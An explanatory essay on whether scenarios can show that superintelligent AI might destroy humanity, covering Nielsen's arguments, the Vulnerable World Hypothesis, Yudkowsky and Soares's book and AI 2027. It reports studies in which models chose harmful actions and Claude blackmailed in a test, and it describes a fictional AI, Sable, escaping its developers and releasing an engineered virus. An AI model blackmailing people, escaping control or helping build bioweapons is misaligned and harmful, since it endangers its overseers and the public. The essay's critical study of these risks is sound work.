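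Good examples had a large effect that lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that has already learned to represent it. They could afford only one training run for each version, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

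Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in a commercial model. They think Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in science fiction would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Training on stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered. They also got large improvements by training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical problems, so fiction may be only one of several ways to improve the model's behavior.

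Some people conclude that researchers should say less in public. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that published descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make AI more likely to go wrong in those ways. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group argues that post-training matters more than pretraining, that one more story makes little difference, and that developers could leave such texts out of the training data. It adds that if a superintelligence's behaviour depends on what people happened to write online, its makers have already failed.

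The lasting effect of good examples counts somewhat against their first point, because it shows that pretraining can still matter after post-training. But the results support their advice to keep writing, because adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Many of those examples also had to describe the danger, since they showed an AI that considers doing harm and decides against it.

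### The wall across the future

Nielsen's third paradox applies even if nobody acts on a warning. If people can describe a path to extinction in detail, then by definition following it doesn't take a superhuman mind, so they can't describe the paths that do. Novelists have a milder version of this problem when they write characters much cleverer than themselves. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge discussed it in a 1993 essay on what would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He said writers who tried to imagine the far future increasingly ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

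Nielsen points out that we can predict some things about ASI, because some limits would apply to any ASI. It couldn't prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics. It probably couldn't solve the halting problem, which would require a general method for telling whether any given computer program will ever stop. It probably also couldn't find fast, exact solutions to every case of certain hard puzzles, such as the most difficult scheduling problems, although nobody has proved that this is impossible.

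Other limits are practical. Physicists needed a huge, expensive accelerator to find the Higgs boson and couldn't have found it just by thinking. An ASI with a perfect theory of physics still couldn't deduce how the human body works, since that depends on accidents of evolution that somebody has to observe. It would have fewer such problems where an accurate theory already exists. For example, people invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, almost entirely by thinking about mathematics they already had.

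These practical limits are hard to predict. Nielsen once wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 couldn't have figured out nuclear weapons without many experiments. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun was enough of a clue, because nothing known at the time could explain how it kept burning.

The third paradox also makes it easy for sceptics to object that a scenario using only methods people understand isn't about ASI at all. Nielsen largely agrees, and says that his concern is "increased scientific and technological ingenuity, harnessed for destruction". An ASI still matters because it could find dangerous methods much sooner and put them within reach of people with little skill or money.

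### Predicting the winner without the moves

Many people who worry about ASI reply that you can predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. If you play chess against a much stronger player, you can be confident that you will lose, though you can't say how. If you could predict your opponent's every move, you would be just as strong. Yudkowsky has used this argument for years.

The comparison with chess assumes that both sides start with equal forces. Even a grandmaster may lose to a decent amateur after giving up enough pieces, and humanity would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. The comparison also assumes that skill makes a large difference. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a careful child, and nobody knows how much of a struggle for the world is like that. We trust chess ratings because they summarise thousands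 of games, but no ASI has ever competed with humanity. Finally, the comparison assumes that an ASI would be trying to beat us, as a chess opponent is, and people disagree about that.

Some of the differences favour the machine. The real world has no fixed list of legal moves, so an ASI might win with something its opponents didn't know was possible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) illustrates this with a time portal. A military adviser in 1825 who learned that a portal was about to open to 2025 couldn't say what weapons would come through it, but should still expect to lose a war against the people on the other side.

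The economist Jason Furman, in a Goodreads review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that an ASI wouldn't necessarily have had two hundred years to develop. The army from 2025 arrives with its weapons already built, whereas an ASI would have to invent and make its own, within the practical limits Nielsen describes and possibly while people watched. The portal example shows that a large enough technological lead is decisive, but not that greater intelligence would produce such a lead before anyone could respond.

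The second reply to Vinge's wall is to describe a path that uses only known means. If those means are enough, an ASI could do at least as well, and probably better. Yudkowsky and Soares do this with a story in the middle of their book. An AI called Sable escapes from its developers, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus. In the crisis that follows, people depend more and more on AI, until Sable no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one way events might go, and expect a real ASI to find a better one.

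The lower bound is only as reliable as the story's weakest step, and the virus is one of the weak steps. Genetic engineering exists, but nobody has shown that it could produce the virus the story requires, and trying to prove it in print would be reckless. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the story is very improbable because it depends on many unlikely events. Defenders of the book answer that Sable pursues several plans at once and has others in reserve, so one failure needn't stop it. This reply works only if a failed attempt doesn't alert people who can shut Sable down.

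Furman's main objection was that he found it hard to imagine Sable going from slightly ahead of its rivals to massively ahead within months, while people had no comparable AI to help them. The book's defenders reply that its argument doesn't require a single AI, and that competition between several could leave developers less time to be careful. But even if they are right, the story only describes what might happen if one AI did pull ahead.

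Other reviewers thought the book relied too heavily on imagined cases. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* said that an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence, and that the authors instead offered "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found examples that didn't quite make sense and premises the authors hadn't fully explained. A review in Lawfare listed three questions the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The chess argument assumes that it would.

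Nielsen reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on Goodreads in September 2025 and recommended it, despite "significant holes at some points in the argument". He thought many of its arguments were important and probably correct, and said that overconfidence at some steps doesn't make the conclusion wrong. He found the case made by people eager to build ASI far weaker.

Nielsen's one substantive disagreement was that the authors treat the problem as losing control of an ASI, whereas he also fears an obedient one. He had argued in 2023 that if a hostile ASI could use some ability to take over the world, a person with an obedient ASI could probably use the same ability to do great damage. So a reader who can't believe in Sable's escape should still ask what its owners could have done with Sable.

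## What scenarios can and cannot establish

To believe in Sable's escape, a reader has to accept a lot at once about what an ASI could do. Nielsen prefers to start with a question that doesn't involve AI. His 2023 essay has readers imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager, with $10,000 and a month's work, build a world-destroying device without arousing suspicion. He also wonders whether some easily made arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons would destroy the world.

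Nielsen uses the oracle to separate the question of whether a recipe for ruin exists from the question of whether an ASI could find one. The first depends on the laws of nature and on what people can already make. The second is about AI, and it arises only if a recipe exists. He keeps them apart because people who hear that an ASI would have godlike powers often reply that no machine could do such things, and the discussion ends.

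Nielsen found that people's instincts about the oracle's answer differed widely and seemed to influence their views on ASI. Many couldn't conceive of such a recipe. Quite a few scientists with a long view of technology could, because they knew how unlikely fire or a nuclear chain reaction would have sounded before anyone had seen one. Their instinct deserves some weight, but it is based on surprises that happened, without a comparable record of disasters that turned out to be impossible.

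### Ice-9 and the rise of oxygen

Nielsen uses Ice-9, an imaginary form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, to challenge one reason for expecting the oracle to answer "no", namely that destroying the world would take a huge amount of energy. Ice-9 is solid at room temperature, and any ordinary water that touches it freezes into more Ice-9. One crystal in the sea would freeze every ocean, and it needn't supply much energy because the freezing spreads by itself.

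The fact that Ice-9 has never formed by chance is little evidence about whether somebody could design it, though people sometimes argue that it would already exist if it were possible. Water molecules have been colliding in the oceans for billions of years, and a single crystal would have been enough. Nielsen finds this somewhat reassuring, since it means Ice-9 is unlikely to form by accident in the next thousand years. But the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of molecules, so those collisions have tried only a minute fraction of them. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that someone who understood water deeply wouldn't search at random. Dangerous new weapons usually come from understanding that directs a search, as with the hydrogen bomb, which never formed by chance but which physicists built within a few years of working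 out how.

The reply does rule out anything nature could easily have produced. It leaves open anything that is almost impossible to produce by accident but easy for people who know how.

Something a little like Ice-9 did once arise by chance. About 2.4 billion years ago, when the atmosphere contained only traces of oxygen, some cyanobacteria evolved the modern form of photosynthesis, which gives off oxygen as waste. This gave them a much better source of energy, but the oxygen very likely poisoned many other organisms and caused a mass extinction. So a microscopic thing that copies itself can change a whole planet. But the change was far slower than in Vonnegut's novel and life survived it, so the example doesn't show that anybody could do the same in a month.

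Nielsen also invents a planet where the oracle would answer "yes". Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide and its sand is magnesium, with a thin protective coating on each grain. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants may never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example doesn't depend on them. Until the inhabitants learned the chemistry, they would find the idea that their planet could burn absurd, just as people on a safe planet would. So the apparent absurdity of a recipe for ruin is poor evidence that none exists.

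### Recipes for ruin and vulnerable worlds

Nielsen's question is close to one Bostrom asked in 2019 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from a "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, three things are true:

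- States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Nobody can reliably solve global problems that need countries to cooperate.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

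A recipe for ruin is a narrower idea. It has to be cheap and easy, and in his 2025 talk Nielsen means something that would end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Bostrom's nearest equivalent is "easy nukes", an imagined history in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. But his black balls also include weapons that only governments could afford, if they gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, and profitable processes whose side effects nobody could control. So the world could be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense without containing any recipes for ruin. Nielsen treats the two ideas as the same in his talk, though he acknowledges in a postscript that his version is "slightly different and more extreme". He also acknowledges there that the first ASI will probably be too expensive to be a recipe for ruin itself, although he expects cheaper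 ones to follow.

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also doesn't think it implies that civilisation is doomed, because people could change how they govern the world. By 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with technology and institutions.

The danger also depends on what defences exist. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous if a working shield already exists. Nielsen worries most about what he calls "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what people did. The only protection against those might be to avoid the research that leads to them.

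### Four hopes

In the 2023 essay, Nielsen says that anyone who wants to feel safe from recipes for ruin has to rely on at least one of four hopes: that no such recipe exists, that an ASI won't be able to find one, that guardrails will keep people from learning what it finds, or that nobody who learns it will be both willing and able to use it. Nielsen strongly doubts all four.

Nielsen gives no numbers, but a made-up example shows how the hopes combine. In it, two people agree about everything except whether a recipe exists. Each figure in the table after the first assumes that the earlier hopes have failed.

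| What would have to happen | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe for ruin exists | 20% | 1% |
| An ASI finds it | 50% | 50% |
| The guardrails fail | 50% | 50% |
| Somebody uses it | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 2.5% | about 0.13% |

The worried person's result is twenty times the sceptic's, entirely because of the first row. Because of that row, the sceptic's total could not exceed 1% even if the sceptic became certain that an ASI would find any recipe, that every guardrail would fail and that somebody would use it. A vivid story about a reckless company or a murderous cult can change only the last three rows, because the storyteller assumes what the first row is meant to estimate, that the recipe works.

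Evidence about the first row has to come from science, as it did when physicists calculated in 1946 whether a bomb could ignite the air. That calculation covered only one candidate, but the oracle knows about every possible one, so Nielsen says nobody can test the Vulnerable World Hypothesis in the usual way. Discoveries such as nuclear fission can still make it more or less plausible.

The 50% estimates in the later rows are also less certain than they look. Guardrails would have to hold on every ASI that anyone builds, for as long as people use them, so a small chance of failure each year could add up to near certainty. A recipe for ruin is also only one way ASI could cause a catastrophe, so 2.5% isn't the worried person's probability of doom.

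### What an ASI could find out

Whether an ASI could find a recipe depends on how much it could speed up science. Nielsen describes three barriers to discovery. The intellectual barrier is that some ideas may be hard for even an ASI to find, though easy to check. The resource barrier is that some discoveries require large equipment, such as the accelerator physicists built to find the Higgs boson. The experimental barrier is that an ASI would need experiments to learn some things, such as how the human body works, because it couldn't deduce them.

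Nielsen expects an ASI to do best where people already have a very accurate theory, because experiments matter less there. The designers of the first hydrogen bombs relied heavily on calculation, since they could hardly study the conditions inside an exploding atomic bomb by experiment. Engineers designed the first stealth fighter largely through theory and simulation. But accurate theory may not be enough. Physicists know the equation that governs water molecules, yet as far as Nielsen knew, they hadn't derived from it the standard equations for how water flows. And the Castle Bravo test went wrong because its designers relied on a theory that left out one important reaction.

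AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit Nielsen's expectation. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI can evidently overcome the intellectual barrier quickly where the rules are fully known and a computer can check the answer, but nobody can check a new drug or virus that way because its effects depend on living bodies.

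Nielsen reports that some biologists doubt AI will be able to design viruses from scratch, while others are fully convinced it will. He also notes that robots might gather data much faster than people do, which could lower the experimental barrier. The hope that an ASI won't find a recipe therefore looks weakest in fields like physics and computing, and stronger, for now, in biology. But many people expect the danger to come from biology first.

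### Stories as evidence

A scenario can still disprove the claim that an outcome is impossible, if each of its steps really is feasible. Writing one also makes people state assumptions that they might otherwise leave vague, so that others can object to them.

Nielsen uses a scenario in this way in his 2025 talk. A member of a doomsday cult asks an ASI to design an unusually contagious and deadly virus and to help release it. Nielsen says he uses the story to draw out objections, not to convince anyone. The objections are about different things. Some people doubt that the virus could exist, so they are questioning whether there is a recipe at all. Others question what an ASI adds, since the cultist could just use a search engine. Nielsen thinks this second objection was a reasonable response to early AI systems, but points out that putting together scattered findings is much of what an outstanding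 scientist does. Other sceptics trust that an ASI will refuse, or that nobody really wants to end the world.

Nielsen thinks the best objection is that society would stop the attack in other ways, by controlling laboratory equipment, screening DNA orders, and using the police and other ASIs. He agrees that people have coped with thousands of inventions by dealing with problems as they arose, but doubts they can keep doing so if dangerous abilities arrive faster than institutions adapt. Defence can also be expensive, even against a threat as old and familiar as fire. By one estimate he cites, Americans spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still had $55 billion in losses.

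With the story, a sceptic and a worried person can at least find the step they disagree about, when otherwise they might simply call each other's views implausible. But they can't use it to work out how likely a catastrophe is. A story of ten steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only about a 35% chance of coming true. Every further detail makes the complete story less likely, because one more thing has to happen.

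Unfortunately, details can also make a story feel more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, even though both events together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

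Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. Gary Marcus was right that the story of Sable needs many unlikely things to happen, but that is weak evidence about the chance of extinction, because an ASI might cause it in countless other ways. The total probability is the sum over all of them, including those nobody has thought of. It can be high even if each one is very unlikely, just as somebody usually wins a lottery even though any particular person is very unlikely to.

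### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is a much more detailed scenario than Nielsen's. In it, a fictional American company automates programming and then AI research, and its systems then reach superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing to build more capable AI, which eventually kills humanity with biological weapons that the scenario describes only in general terms. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

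The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) says that a lot of effort went into filling *AI 2027* with "concrete, falsifiable predictions" so that people could check the story against events. It uses the results as an extra way to forecast AI. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that studied the models behind the story before publication, also judged the story as a forecast. Its forecasters found it "farfetched" and expected progress to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention.

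By February 2026, measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, though *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls this a worse indicator. At the 65% pace, the leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. The AI Futures Project attributes part of this to a METR study of AI's effect on programmers, published after the scenario. AI companies were earning more than the scenario had predicted, however, according to one of the graders in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

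The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. A year after calling the story farfetched, FutureSearch thought many of the story's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic gave some support to the mechanism that drives the plot, AI speeding up AI research.

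This is a respectable record for such specific predictions, and a reason to take the authors' view of the next year or two seriously. It is much weaker evidence about how the scenario ends. A correct prediction of a company's revenue doesn't test whether its AI would turn on people, or succeed if it did. The steps that matter most for existential risk are still to come, and even a perfect record on the early steps wouldn't make the later ones likely.

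Nielsen distrusts forecasts of this kind for much the same reason he distrusts the probability of doom. They treat ASI as something that happens to people. The two endings of *AI 2027* partly address this concern, because a choice determines which one happens.

### Toy models

Nielsen's comparison with early climate science suggests that settling such arguments would take better models, tested against observations. In 1896 Arrhenius calculated that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth. Ångström thought the carbon dioxide already there absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. Both accounts were coherent, and adding detail to either would not have settled the disagreement. Later scientists divided the atmosphere into layers and found that extra carbon dioxide in the thin upper air still traps heat, even where the air below can absorb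 no more. They then tested and improved their models against decades of observations.

AI researchers can make some progress of this kind, for example by measuring how often guardrails fail or how much AI speeds up research. But Nielsen thinks ASI will remain harder to predict than the climate, which detailed physical models can plausibly predict. The obstacle is again Vinge's wall, since an ASI far cleverer than the people making the models might do something decisive that nobody could have foreseen.

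Nielsen describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance he respects enormously, who thinks the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is extremely unlikely. Nielsen thinks it is probably true, and neither could prove their view. He expects them to find out who is right when ASI arrives, and he hopes he is wrong.
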